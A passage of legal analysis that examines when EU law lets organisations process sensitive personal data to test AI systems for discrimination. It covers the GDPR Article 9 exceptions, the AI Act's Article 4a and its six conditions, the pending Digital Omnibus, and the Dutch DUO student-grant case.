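### Why the exceptions rarely help a recruiter

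Article 9(2) of the GDPR lists ten exceptions to the ban on using sensitive data. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say these exceptions must be interpreted narrowly. A company that qualifies for one must still comply with the rest of the GDPR.

Explicit consent, in point (a), is as doubtful here as it is for automated hiring decisions, because applicants may not feel free to refuse. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius consider asking rejected applicants after the company has filled the post, when a refusal can no longer hurt them. This makes consent more credible, though questions about religion or sexual orientation remain awkward. This approach does not cover the applicants the company hired, who now depend on it as employees.

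Consent also produces an unrepresentative sample if too many people refuse. In the hiring round described earlier, the model selected 400 of 800 majority applicants and 70 of 200 minority applicants. Suppose that 80% of those selected in each group later agree to take part in the test, along with 40% of the rejected majority applicants and 20% of the rejected minority applicants. The company would then have data on 320 selected and 160 rejected people from the majority, and on 56 selected and 26 rejected people from the minority. The selection rates in this sample would be 67% for the majority and 68% for the minority, which would hide the real gap of 15 points.

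Consent works better when the person asking has no power over the person answering. A software vendor could pay volunteers to submit their CVs and state their ethnicity, then test its model on those CVs. But the volunteers may differ from real job applicants.

Under point (b), an employer may process sensitive data to meet obligations or exercise rights under employment and social security law, but only as far as EU law, national law or a collective agreement permits. Dutch law, for example, lets employers process health data when necessary for an employee's return to work after illness. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius knew of no EU or national law that used this exception for testing AI systems.

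Point (e) covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". Under *Meta Platforms*, the person must have deliberately chosen to make the data accessible to the general public, so visiting a website or sending a CV to one employer is not enough. If an applicant's public profile states that she chairs a Jewish students' association, the exception may cover that statement. Most people publish no such information, and those who do may differ from the rest of their group.

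Point (f) allows processing that is necessary for legal claims. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius read this exception as covering only actual disputes, so on their reading the recruiter can't rely on it to test its model just to avoid being sued for discrimination. If a rejected applicant sues, the recruiter may use sensitive data that it needs for its defence, but by then the model has affected everyone who applied.

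Substantial public interest, in point (g), is the exception that best fits the aim of preventing discrimination, but a company can rely on it only if an EU or national law provides for it. That law must be proportionate and contain safeguards. The United Kingdom has such a law for monitoring equality. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, at least six other jurisdictions outside the EU have something similar: Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa. The Dutch government announced plans in 2020 to create an exception for developing algorithmic models, but had not done so when they wrote.

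Point (j), on research and statistics, also depends on EU or national law. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows the use of sensitive data for research or statistics without consent if this is necessary and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. A German recruiter could try to argue that a bias test is statistics, but this is uncertain because the test is part of running a commercial hiring tool and the company cannot easily show that its interests substantially outweigh those of the applicants. The argument that the test is scientific research is weaker. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, describes research as independent work that adds to society's general knowledge, and an internal audit hardly fits that description.

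### Whether the law needed a new exception

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the GDPR does prevent organisations from collecting sensitive data to fight discrimination, although some equality lawyers have suggested otherwise. The GDPR's exceptions support their view, because apart from consent, nearly all the promising ones require a law that did not exist. They set out arguments for and against creating such a law.

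The main argument for an exception is that organisations need sensitive data to find discrimination. A company that finds a disparity can try to correct its model, and can stop using the model if that fails. Regulators and researchers could also check systems more easily if organisations held this data, although researchers would benefit only if organisations shared it. People might also trust an organisation more if they knew that it tested for discrimination. The scholars consider this symbolic argument weak, along with the opposing argument that people trust organisations that do not collect sensitive data.

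Several objections concern the storage of sensitive data. Many people dislike having their ethnicity or sexual orientation on file even if nobody looks at it, and European courts recognise that merely storing personal data interferes with privacy. Outsiders or staff may gain access to the records. Stored data may also be used for new purposes, which is known as "function creep". A company that holds data on sexual orientation for bias testing might later use them for marketing, or the police might demand them. These dangers are greatest for the people the test is supposed to protect. For example, a leaked list of applicants' ethnicity is likely to harm Roma applicants more than the majority.

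Safeguards could reduce these risks. A company could delete the data after the test, or an outside body could hold it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius suggest the Dutch statistics office or researchers approved by a regulator, but they note that the cost and practicality need more study. They also mention synthetic data, but its usefulness for testing and its privacy benefits are disputed. None of these measures removes the need to collect sensitive data.

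Organisations could also abuse an exception to the ban by claiming to fight discrimination while they build large files on vulnerable groups. Lawmakers can respond by allowing only strictly necessary processing, and only for systems that carry a serious risk of discrimination. But someone has to judge what is necessary, and the scholars observed that the Commission's first proposal for the AI Act appeared to let the developer decide which safeguards were appropriate. The risk of abuse therefore depends heavily on whether anyone outside the company checks the developer's judgement.

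Their last objection is that the technology for building non-discriminatory AI is immature, so collecting ethnicity data does not guarantee a fair system. That is a good reason not to promise too much, but it is a weaker argument against testing for bias than against trying to correct it. A company can find a 15-point gap without knowing how to correct the model, and may decide not to use the model because of it.

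The case for a narrow exception seems stronger than the case against any. Without one, people at risk of discrimination keep their data private but may never find out why they were rejected. Lawmakers partly accepted this reasoning when they adopted the AI Act. Since July 2026, Article 4a of the Act has allowed sensitive data to be used for bias testing under strict conditions.

### The pending amendment to the GDPR

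The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, in November 2025. The part on AI became the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, but the part on data, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October 2026 that member states had agreed their position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

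The Commission wants a new exception for sensitive data that remain in AI developers' data sets or models. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes this exception as narrowly framed. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German summary of the Council's position, the data may be present only incidentally and as a residue, and a company may not collect them deliberately. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

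This would help the recruiter with the mosque and trade union entries in its old applications, but not with a bias test, which uses sensitive data on purpose. Under the Council's May draft, the exception does not apply when sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, and a controller must then rely on the existing exceptions or on other EU law, such as the AI Act's rules on bias. The duty to delete could even make testing harder, because a recruiter that removes every mention of religion from its training data loses the information it would need to compare religious groups, while proxies for religion remain.

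Latvia argued in comments to the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality. This concern is relevant to bias because a simple points formula can disadvantage a minority as much as a trained model can.

Tests by sex and age could benefit more. Both the Commission's proposal and the Council's position would let a company rely on a legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A recital in the proposal, repeated in the May draft, gives detecting and removing bias as an example of an interest that may benefit people and society. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that the Council's text would almost automatically put AI companies' interests above people's rights. But KIberblick reads the text as keeping the duty to weigh those interests against people's rights. Under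 either reading, a legitimate interest is a legal basis under Article 6 and does not lift the ban in Article 9.

White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council did not adopt the Commission's change to the definition of personal data. The Council proposes a separate rule on pseudonymised data, which can be tied to a person only with additional information. According to KIberblick, such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people in it. An independent institute that received pseudonymised applicant records might then be able to analyse ethnicity without being subject to the GDPR. An auditor working on the recruiter's behalf would still be bound by the GDPR, and the recruiter would still need an exception to collect the data.

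The Commission also wants to rewrite Article 22 so that it states when a company may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. That would remove one argument against fully automated hiring, though the recruiter would still have to show that automation was necessary for a contract. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), found that an early Council text appeared to drop the new structure. The May draft also keeps the wording of a right, but its preamble retains the point that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. If this made more automated decisions lawful, the safeguards from which the Garante derived a duty to check for discrimination would apply in more cases.

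Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June 2026 its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. It largely preserves safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since proposed many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 of those on the GDPR and electronic privacy. A dispute within the largest group, the European People's Party, led to a pause in the talks, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv. CENTR's *EU Policy Update* (2026) notes that Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, hoped for an agreement by then. Rudl expects Parliament to adopt its position only in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. Article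 9 continues to apply in its present form until they agree.

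## When the AI Act allows sensitive data to be used against bias

Article 10(5) of the 2024 AI Act would have let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, with the rest of Article 10, but no company was ever able to use it because the amendment to the AI Act replaced it with Article 4a on 27 July 2026. Article 4a covers many more organisations.

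In recital 9 of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council explain the extension by saying that deployers as well as providers can cause harmful bias, and that such bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk. Their example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences, which could in effect exclude some groups from a public service.

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would also have loosened the standard:

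| Who may use sensitive data | Article 10(5) of 2024 | Commission proposal | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | If strictly necessary | If necessary | If strictly necessary |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | No | If necessary and proportionate | If strictly necessary |

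In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the EDPS supported the proposed extension in principle, because an uncorrected bias can harm everyone the system is later used to assess and no list of high-risk systems will be complete. To keep the exception narrow, they asked lawmakers to restore the words "strictly necessary" for everyone, and lawmakers did so. Lawmakers also added the example of permits and licences after the two authorities had asked for an example. The authorities also asked that, outside the high-risk list, the exception apply only where bias threatens "sufficiently serious" harm, but those words are not in the final text.

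### What strict necessity requires

Article 4a keeps the conditions of Article 10(5) almost word for word, so most of the analysis of the old text in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) still holds. The phrase "strictly necessary" comes from the CJEU's case law on data protection. A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would achieve the aim effectively. In *Schecke* (2010), the Court struck down rules on publishing the names of individuals who received EU farm subsidies, because it could think of less harmful ways to inform the public. The word "strictly" adds a requirement of precision. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court struck down the directive on storing telephone and internet records because its limits were not precise enough.

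The recruiter would therefore need a more specific purpose than "looking for bias", such as finding out whether its model's selection rate for ethnic-minority applicants is more than ten percentage points below the rate for majority applicants. It would have to choose the test that needs the smallest amount of sensitive data, and delete the data once the test is done, because the risk of a leak grows the longer the data is kept.

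A precise purpose also determines how many people the company may ask. Van Bekkum points out that a subsample will often be enough, and that statisticians can calculate the smallest adequate one. In the earlier hiring round, with 800 majority and 200 minority applicants, a true gap of 15 points would almost always reach two standard errors. It would do so about four times in five with a random half of the applicants, and about half the time with a random quarter. A company looking only for gaps of 15 points or more would struggle to explain why it needs everyone's ethnicity. For gaps of five points, even the full round is too small, so the company has good reason to ask everyone and to repeat the test in later rounds.

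The same reasoning counts against tests that are too small to show anything. A company that expects 20 minority applicants cannot claim that it needs their ethnicity to detect a moderate gap, because the data will probably not reveal one. Small samples are a particular problem for disability, because disabled applicants include people who are blind, deaf or chronically ill, and a model may treat each group differently. Comparing all disabled applicants with everyone else can hide these differences, but most of the separate groups will be too small to compare. The company may learn more by checking whether its tool penalises career gaps or unusual CV layouts, which requires no applicant's health data.

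Van Bekkum expects providers to have difficulty meeting the strict necessity requirement, partly because methods for preventing discrimination are immature and the AI Act does not explain how bias relates to discrimination. A company that wants to use ethnicity data to retrain its model, not just test it, has to show that the retraining is likely to help.

### The six conditions

Article 4a(1) lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for the bias examination and correction that Article 10(2)(f) and (g) require. Providers must apply "appropriate safeguards" and meet all six of the following conditions, (a) to (f).

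Under point (a), a provider may not use sensitive data if it could detect and correct bias effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. A substitute that gives unreliable results does not count. Van Bekkum gives an example, based on a real Dutch audit, of an agency that looks for grant fraud using students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Public statistics on ethnicity by postcode would probably not be an adequate substitute for the students' own data, because they cover everyone in an area and not just students with grants. A provider usually needs some real sensitive data to generate realistic synthetic records, and Van Bekkum thinks the exception could cover this use too. That seems sensible if the provider generates the records from a small sample and then deletes the sample, because this exposes fewer people's data.

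Point (b) requires technical limits on re-use, along with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation. The recruiter could store applicants' answers about ethnicity under random codes, in a separate system that returns only group totals. A staff handbook rule against other uses is not a technical limit. Measures that are good enough in 2026 may be inadequate by 2029, because the state of the art advances.

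Under point (c), only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality may see the data, and the company must control and document their access. The staff who choose applicants should not have access, because the data would allow them to discriminate directly. A firm with two people in its personnel department may find it hard to separate these roles.

Point (d) forbids the provider to transmit or transfer the data to other parties, or otherwise let them access it. Van Bekkum concludes that providers may not build data-sharing platforms under the exception. For instance, ten vendors of hiring software could not pool their records on Roma applicants, although a larger sample would make each vendor's test more reliable. They could still combine their totals if the numbers are large enough that nobody can identify an individual from them.

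Point (e) requires the provider to delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. If a test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so the deadline for deletion is the end of the retention period, which the provider should set before the test begins. If a test finds bias, the provider can reasonably keep the data until it has tested the corrected model, because it needs that test to know whether the correction worked.

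Point (f) requires the provider to explain why it strictly needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough. This explanation must appear in the records of processing that the GDPR already requires. The recruiter's record would be more convincing if it described a trial of a substitute and reported how often that substitute was wrong.

No authority has to approve these reasons in advance, so the company itself first decides whether they are sufficient. This leaves room for the abuse that van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared. The GDPR provides a partial check by requiring an impact assessment for large-scale processing of sensitive data. But a company that underestimates the risk will not consult the data protection authority, which may never see the company's records unless someone complains.

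The six conditions are also a minimum. Van Bekkum describes the GDPR's principles as a safety net where the listed safeguards are not enough. The accuracy principle, for example, raises the question of who decides an applicant's ethnicity. The company could let applicants describe themselves or apply fixed criteria, such as their parents' countries of birth. After *Jyske Finans*, a single criterion would not be enough, and van Bekkum knows of no established best practice. Self-description seems preferable for a hiring test because it leaves the choice with the applicant. But discrimination often depends on how others see a person, so some of those affected may not identify with the group concerned.

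### What paragraph 2 adds

Paragraph 2 extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The exception is now available to an employer that buys a ranking tool, and to a car insurer or letting agency that uses an AI system.

In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze, a Dutch dating app, could and should adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. As van Bekkum noted, no exception at the time allowed the company to use its members' ethnicity for this, and Article 10(5) would not have helped because dating apps are not high-risk. Paragraph 2 would allow Breeze to process that data if it met the conditions.

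All six conditions apply here as well. The processing must also be strictly necessary to address possible biases that are likely to cause one of the three kinds of harm listed in Article 10(2)(f). A shop that wanted to use data on its customers' religion to check who receives its gardening newsletter would almost certainly fail this test.

The threshold is lower than the one the data protection authorities wanted, because almost any systematic disadvantage for an ethnic group affects the fundamental right to non-discrimination. The strict necessity test partly makes up for this, since a company has to weigh the intrusion against the harm it hopes to prevent, and a slight harm will rarely justify keeping records of people's health. But the company makes this assessment itself, and an authority could have more easily enforced a requirement in the article that the harm be serious.

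Paragraph 2 ends by stating that it creates no obligation to detect or correct bias. The Commission's draft said only that these organisations "may" process the data, and the authorities warned that this left unclear whether lawmakers wanted to extend the duty in Article 10 to everyone. The final wording settles this for the AI Act. Duties under other laws remain, and in practice the exception makes the GDPR's duties harder to evade. Until July 2026, a car insurer could argue that Article 9 of the GDPR prevented it from checking its fully automated refusals for ethnic bias. An insurer that does not check them now has to explain why it didn't use the exception.

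The exception covers only AI systems and models. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer outputs from inputs, and its preamble excludes simpler traditional software. Van Bekkum notes that the boundary depends on context and that providers must assess it themselves. A delivery company that ranks its riders with a fixed formula may therefore have a duty under the GDPR to check for discrimination, but no exception that lets it use data on their ethnicity to do so.

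Decisions made entirely by people are in a similar position. The recruiter may examine its managers' past hiring decisions for ethnic bias if it uses those decisions to train a model. If it does not train a model, it can hardly rely on Article 4a to examine the same decisions, even though the managers may have discriminated just as much.

### How the exception fits the GDPR

The GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, in Article 9(2)(g), requires a basis in law, which Article 4a of the AI Act provides. Recital 70 of the AI Act presented the 2024 exception as a matter of substantial public interest. Recital 9 of the amending regulation does the same for Article 4a, on the ground that detecting and correcting bias protects people from its effects, including discrimination. Recital 9 also cites the matching provisions in the separate data protection laws for EU institutions and for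 police and prosecutors, so they can use the exception too.

Lifting the ban in Article 9 is only half of what a controller needs. It must also have a legal basis under Article 6, as for any personal data, and the right one depends on who carries out the test:

| Who tests | Most likely basis under Article 6(1) |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system, once Article 10 applies to it | Legal obligation, point (c) |
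| Private company without such an obligation | Legitimate interest, point (f) |
| Public authority without such an obligation | Public task, point (e), if a law gives it that task |

Van Bekkum considers a legal obligation the most plausible basis for providers, because Article 10(2) contains a concrete duty to examine data for bias. The EDPB has accepted a comparable argument about the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) acknowledge that the platforms' duty to protect minors can be a legal basis under point (c), provided the controller shows that the processing is necessary and proportionate.

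Paragraph 2 creates no obligation, so a private company that relies on it will usually need a legitimate interest. In a report on its consultation, the EDPB (2026) records support for its view that a legitimate interest may justify platforms' voluntary investigations into illegal content under the DSA. Voluntary bias tests seem at least as easy to justify, and van Bekkum cites CJEU case law for the view that protecting fundamental rights is a legitimate interest.

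The legal basis affects whether people can object to the processing. If a company relies on a legitimate interest, they can object, and the company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They have no such right when the company is fulfilling a legal obligation. Van Bekkum warns that if too many people object, the remaining data may no longer be representative. A deployer's test is therefore more vulnerable to objections than a provider's, even if both ask the same applicants the same question. The GDPR's fairness principle is a weak basis for claiming a legal obligation instead, because an obligation under point (c) should be clear from the law, and the duty to test has to be inferred from several provisions.

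In their joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS stressed that data protection authorities are "first and foremost" responsible for supervising processing under this exception. A company that fails any of the six conditions cannot rely on the exception, so it breaches Article 9 of the GDPR, which these authorities enforce. For high-risk systems, the authorities that enforce the AI Act will also have a role, because the amended Article 10(1) requires data sets to meet the criteria in Article 4a(1) where relevant.

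### The start date

Article 4a has applied since the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It belongs to Chapter I of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, and lawmakers set no later date for it. Recital 9 is less clear, since it refers to the AI Act's "entry into application", which could mean the general start date of 2 August 2026, but the two dates are only six days apart and both have passed.

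Lawmakers explain in recital 9 that providers should be able to detect and correct bias lawfully while they prepare for the duties in Article 10, which start later.

A lawyer could argue that paragraph 1 does not yet cover the recruiter's model, because the rules that classify it as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. In that case, the model would be one of the "other AI systems" in paragraph 2, and the company could still test it. The company's legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR will change in December 2027. Until then, it has no binding duty under Article 10 of the AI Act and must rely on a legitimate interest.

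### Collecting new data

The recruiter's old files do not record ethnicity, so it would have to collect that data. Article 4a does not prevent this, because it allows "processing", which includes collection under the GDPR. Van Bekkum likewise reads the 2024 version as allowing collection.

Re-using sensitive data that a company already holds can be more intrusive than collecting new data, so strict necessity may not favour re-use. Suppose that 60 applicants told the company about a disability because they needed help at the interview. They did not expect the company to use this information to test a model, and the data leave out applicants with disabilities who needed no help. After making its decision, the company could instead send applicants a short form that explains the test. This would be more transparent and would probably produce more representative data.

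The exception lets a company ask for sensitive data but does not oblige people to answer. Since the legal basis is not consent, the company could in theory make the question compulsory. That would be hard to defend as the least intrusive method, and an applicant who has to state her religion before an interview may reasonably suspect that the answer will count against her. If the form is voluntary, the answers may again be unrepresentative, which can hide a real gap. Van Bekkum considers it unclear whether providers can get the data they need. The company should therefore report how many people in each outcome group answered, and distrust the result if few did.

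### An outside auditor

The recruiter may want an independent auditor to test its model, because applicants have little reason to trust a company that checks itself. The auditor is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 4a gives it no permission of its own. Point (d) is another obstacle, because it prohibits access by "other parties".

It is unclear whether those words cover an auditor. The GDPR distinguishes third parties from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf and follow its instructions, but Article 4a uses neither term. A strict reading would exclude every outside firm, including the cloud services where many companies store their data, and lawmakers can hardly have intended that. Point (c) supports a more lenient reading, because it requires authorised persons to keep the data confidential but does not require them to be employees. But courts interpret exceptions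 to Article 9 narrowly, and point (d) covers even access without a transfer.

Sharing the data with a processor under a strict contract is probably acceptable. An auditor that decides for itself what to do with the data would be a controller, and passing the data to it would very likely breach point (d). It is safer for the auditor to design the test and inspect the code, while the company runs the test on its own systems and gives the auditor only group totals. But the auditor then cannot easily tell whether the company used the right data.

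Van Bekkum suggests that a trusted third party could be a useful additional safeguard. A body that already holds the data lawfully, such as a national statistics office, might supply the provider with anonymised data. The provider would not pass sensitive data to anyone, so it would not breach point (d).

### Testing a finished system and monitoring it in use

Van Bekkum reads the 2024 exception as limited to training, validation and testing data. On this reading, a provider may not collect sensitive data to look for bias in the model itself or in the way customers use it. He thinks lawmakers chose this limit deliberately to prevent providers from processing sensitive data continuously throughout a system's life.

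This limit may still apply to providers of high-risk systems, because paragraph 1 still refers to the duties in Article 10, while paragraph 2 does not. If van Bekkum's reading is right, the provider of a car insurance system may look for ethnic bias in its model's decisions, while the vendor of a hiring tool, which can do more damage, may examine only its data sets. The recruiter can avoid this problem by relying on paragraph 2 as a deployer, but a vendor that does not use its own tool cannot.

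Paragraph 1 can also be read less restrictively, because it covers bias detection "in relation to high-risk AI systems" and testing data exist to evaluate a system. It would make little sense to let a vendor record the ethnicity of the people in its testing data but forbid it to compare how the model ranks different ethnic groups, so the vendor should be able to run that comparison before release. Paragraph 1 gives much weaker support for collecting data on applicants after release.

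After release, the vendor's customers are better placed than the vendor to test for bias. Each employer can rely on paragraph 2 to compare its own results, but point (d) stops it from sharing applicants' sensitive data with the vendor. The employer can send totals instead, such as the numbers of applicants and selections in each group. Van Bekkum criticised the Act for not requiring deployers to cooperate with providers in removing discriminatory effects, and the amendment did not add this requirement. A vendor that needs these totals for its own monitoring should require them in its contracts.

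Monitoring takes more work when the data must be deleted, but it is still possible. After each hiring round, the recruiter can calculate its results, delete the individual answers and keep the totals. If 40 minority applicants answer in each of five rounds, the company can combine the totals to compare selection rates using data from all 200, while never holding more than 40 of their individual answers at once. Totals can still reveal personal information. If a table shows only one Jewish applicant, who was rejected, colleagues might identify that person.

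Once the company deletes the individual records, it cannot divide the same applicants by age as well as ethnicity, or check whether the people it hired from each group did equally well in the job. It therefore has to decide in advance which comparisons it needs. It also has to justify each new collection separately, because a permanent register of applicants' ethnicity would be hard to reconcile with strict necessity or the duty to delete.

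### Data outside the exception

The recruiter does not need Article 4a to compare results by sex or age, because these are not sensitive data. The six conditions do not apply to such a test, so an outside auditor may receive the figures if the ordinary rules of the GDPR permit it. To find out how its model treats minority women over 50, however, the recruiter also needs each person's ethnicity, which is sensitive, and the whole set of linked records should then meet the conditions.

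Trade union membership and political opinions are sensitive data, but the equality directives do not protect them. The exception can still apply, because paragraph 2 covers biases that harm fundamental rights, and the EU Charter protects political opinion and the right to join a union.

Article 4a of the AI Act covers only the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, which do not include criminal records. The GDPR regulates data on convictions separately, in Article 10, and generally requires official control or a specific law. A company that suspects its model treats former offenders unfairly must therefore look elsewhere, usually to national law, for permission to use conviction data.

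### A language model without a defined group of users

Article 4a(2) covers AI models as well as systems, so the developer of a large language model can rely on it in principle. But it is difficult for the developer to show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary, because it does not know whether customers will use the model to rank applicants, answer patients' questions or write advertisements, and each use could disadvantage different groups.

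Van Bekkum describes a similar difficulty with hiring software that a Greek provider rents to a Dutch employer. The provider cannot reliably remove discriminatory effects without knowing where and on whom the employer will use the software, and even the meaning of ethnicity varies between countries. The problem is extreme for general-purpose models. A developer that labelled the people who wrote its training texts by religion, in case some use proved biased, would process sensitive data about an enormous number of people for no specific purpose.

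The developer could make a better case for a narrower test. If many customers use the model to assess CVs, it could recruit volunteers from several groups in one country and compare how the model scores their applications. Under point (a), it would first have to show that other data would not be enough. Invented CVs with different names would be enough for some questions, and they involve no real applicants. The developer would need real people's data only to test how the model responds to differences that invented CVs do not reproduce, such as how people from different groups describe their work. The company that builds the hiring tool is usually better placed to run such a test, because it knows who will apply.

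### How much the amendment repaired

Van Bekkum identified three limitations of the 2024 exception: only providers could use it, it covered only bias in data sets, and the Act did not specify which biases to remove. Paragraph 2 largely removes the first limitation, and it removes the second for everyone except providers of high-risk systems. The third remains, and van Bekkum worries that smaller providers in particular may lack the knowledge to deal with bias effectively without further guidance. But a law could hardly list the relevant biases for every use, because they differ so much between, for example, a hiring tool, a dating app and a medical scanner.

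Van Bekkum nevertheless welcomed the exception as one of the first attempts by any legislature to balance data protection and non-discrimination in this field. The wider version is harder to assess. It covers the organisations that see how systems treat people in practice, which makes it much more useful for finding bias, but it also allows far more organisations to hold sensitive data, including small ones with little experience of protecting them. Stephan Geering, chief privacy officer of the education software company Blackboard, said "the balance isn't quite right yet", as Roccia reports in *A view from Brussels*.

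### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, which could resolve several of these questions, but the work has repeatedly taken longer than expected. In November 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year* (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025) reported that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, expected the guidelines in early 2026, with a public consultation to follow. According to the joint opinion of January 2026, they would come "later this year". When Parliament approved the amendment to the AI Act, Roccia wrote that a first draft could come soon and that the two bodies might adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

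There was still no sign of a published draft in early December 2026. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), an overview of how the two laws interact, last updated on 28 October, lists bias detection as a point of overlap but does not mention joint guidelines.

Their position on bias is therefore known only from what officials have said about the plan. According to Roccia, the EDPB legal officer Gintarė Pažereckaitė announced that the guidelines would cover bias detection and include concrete examples. Roccia adds that the EDPB recognises the importance of detecting bias but is bound by the GDPR's strict limits on sensitive data. An example involving an outside auditor would be especially useful, because point (d) leaves companies unsure whether they may use one. Until the guidelines appear, a company that relies on Article 4a has to defend its own interpretation to its data protection authority,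 and its written reasons under point (f) will be the main evidence.

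## Testing for bias without collecting sensitive data

Under point (a) of Article 4a, the recruiter has to consider other data before it asks applicants about their ethnicity. It could use official statistics, estimates from names and addresses, anonymised records, synthetic records, or methods that need no information about groups. Official statistics have the best record so far. They showed how a Dutch government agency had put thousands of students at a disadvantage, even though the agency had never recorded where their families came from.

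### The DUO case

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023 it chose students for fraud checks in two stages. A simple formula gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180, with more points for vocational education, a younger age and a shorter distance from the parents' home. Staff then went through the list and decided whom to check. A contractor visited those students' addresses. If DUO concluded that a student did not live there, it reclaimed the grant and could impose a fine.

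In June 2023 Dutch media reported that the checks fell disproportionately on students with a migration background. The minister stopped the selection process. The evidence at the time consisted only of surnames and estimates, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The consultancy PwC had migration statistics only by postcode. *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, a November 2024 letter to parliament from the education ministry (Ministerie van OCW), reports that PwC found it plausible that applicants from neighbourhoods where many residents have a migration background faced more checks than the risk profile would predict.

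In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, provided better figures from its data on where residents and their parents were born. For its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation that tests algorithms for bias, asked the office about 1,401 groups of students, such as everyone in a given risk category or everyone staff had selected for a check. The office counted how many students in each group had a Dutch, European or non-European background. It rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people, so neither DUO nor the auditors learned the origin of any individual student.

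In 2014, 248,650 students received the grant, and 22% of them had a non-European migration background, meaning that they or at least one parent were born outside Europe. The auditors compared them with students of Dutch origin:

| What happened to the student | Students with a non-European background, compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The formula classified them as high risk | 2.0 times as often |
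| Staff selected them for a home visit | 6.2 times as often |
| They received a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times as often |

Testing the formula alone would have missed much of the bias, because the manual selection made it worse. Among students the formula had classified as high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. The work instructions may have caused the difference, for instance by exempting student houses from visits.

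The figures covered every recipient, so sampling error was not a concern. But they could not show whether students with a migration background misused the grant more often. DUO checked these students more, so it found more misuse among them, and the random samples were too small to answer the question. The figures also count the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch. Statistics based on birthplace would likewise not reveal bias against Roma families who have lived in a country for generations.

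### What the government and the authority concluded

The minister apologised in March 2024 for indirect discrimination. In its November letter, the Ministerie van OCW added that the discrimination was unjustified, partly because DUO had neither based its selection on validated research nor properly evaluated it. A Dutch court had ruled in October that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit that followed such a selection. The government therefore decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands resulting from these checks since 2012. It expected this to affect about 10,000 students and acknowledged that some had deliberately misused the grant.

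The Dutch data protection authority found a violation of the GDPR in its own report, published on 11 November 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reports that the authority considered the processing discriminatory and therefore unlawful, because DUO had no objective justification for its three criteria. The authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that treating people differently on other grounds without justification is "just as much discrimination", as quoted in PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). This idea of discrimination is broader than the one in the equality directives, which do not cover type of education or distance from home.

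In a letter of 2 April, *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (Ministerie van OCW, 2026), the minister accepted that the state was liable because DUO's decisions had breached both the ban on discrimination and the GDPR. The state will offer €500 to students whom DUO visited but did not penalise, and €2,000 plus interest to those it penalised. The scheme will cost about €80 million, half of it for administration.

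One of the most useful tests in the case needed no data on origin. DUO checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 and found that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and for students in higher education. The recruiter could similarly interview some applicants at random and check whether the features that raise an applicant's score in its model predict good work. That would test the company's justification for the model, but would not show which groups the model disadvantages.

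### Whether a company could use official statistics

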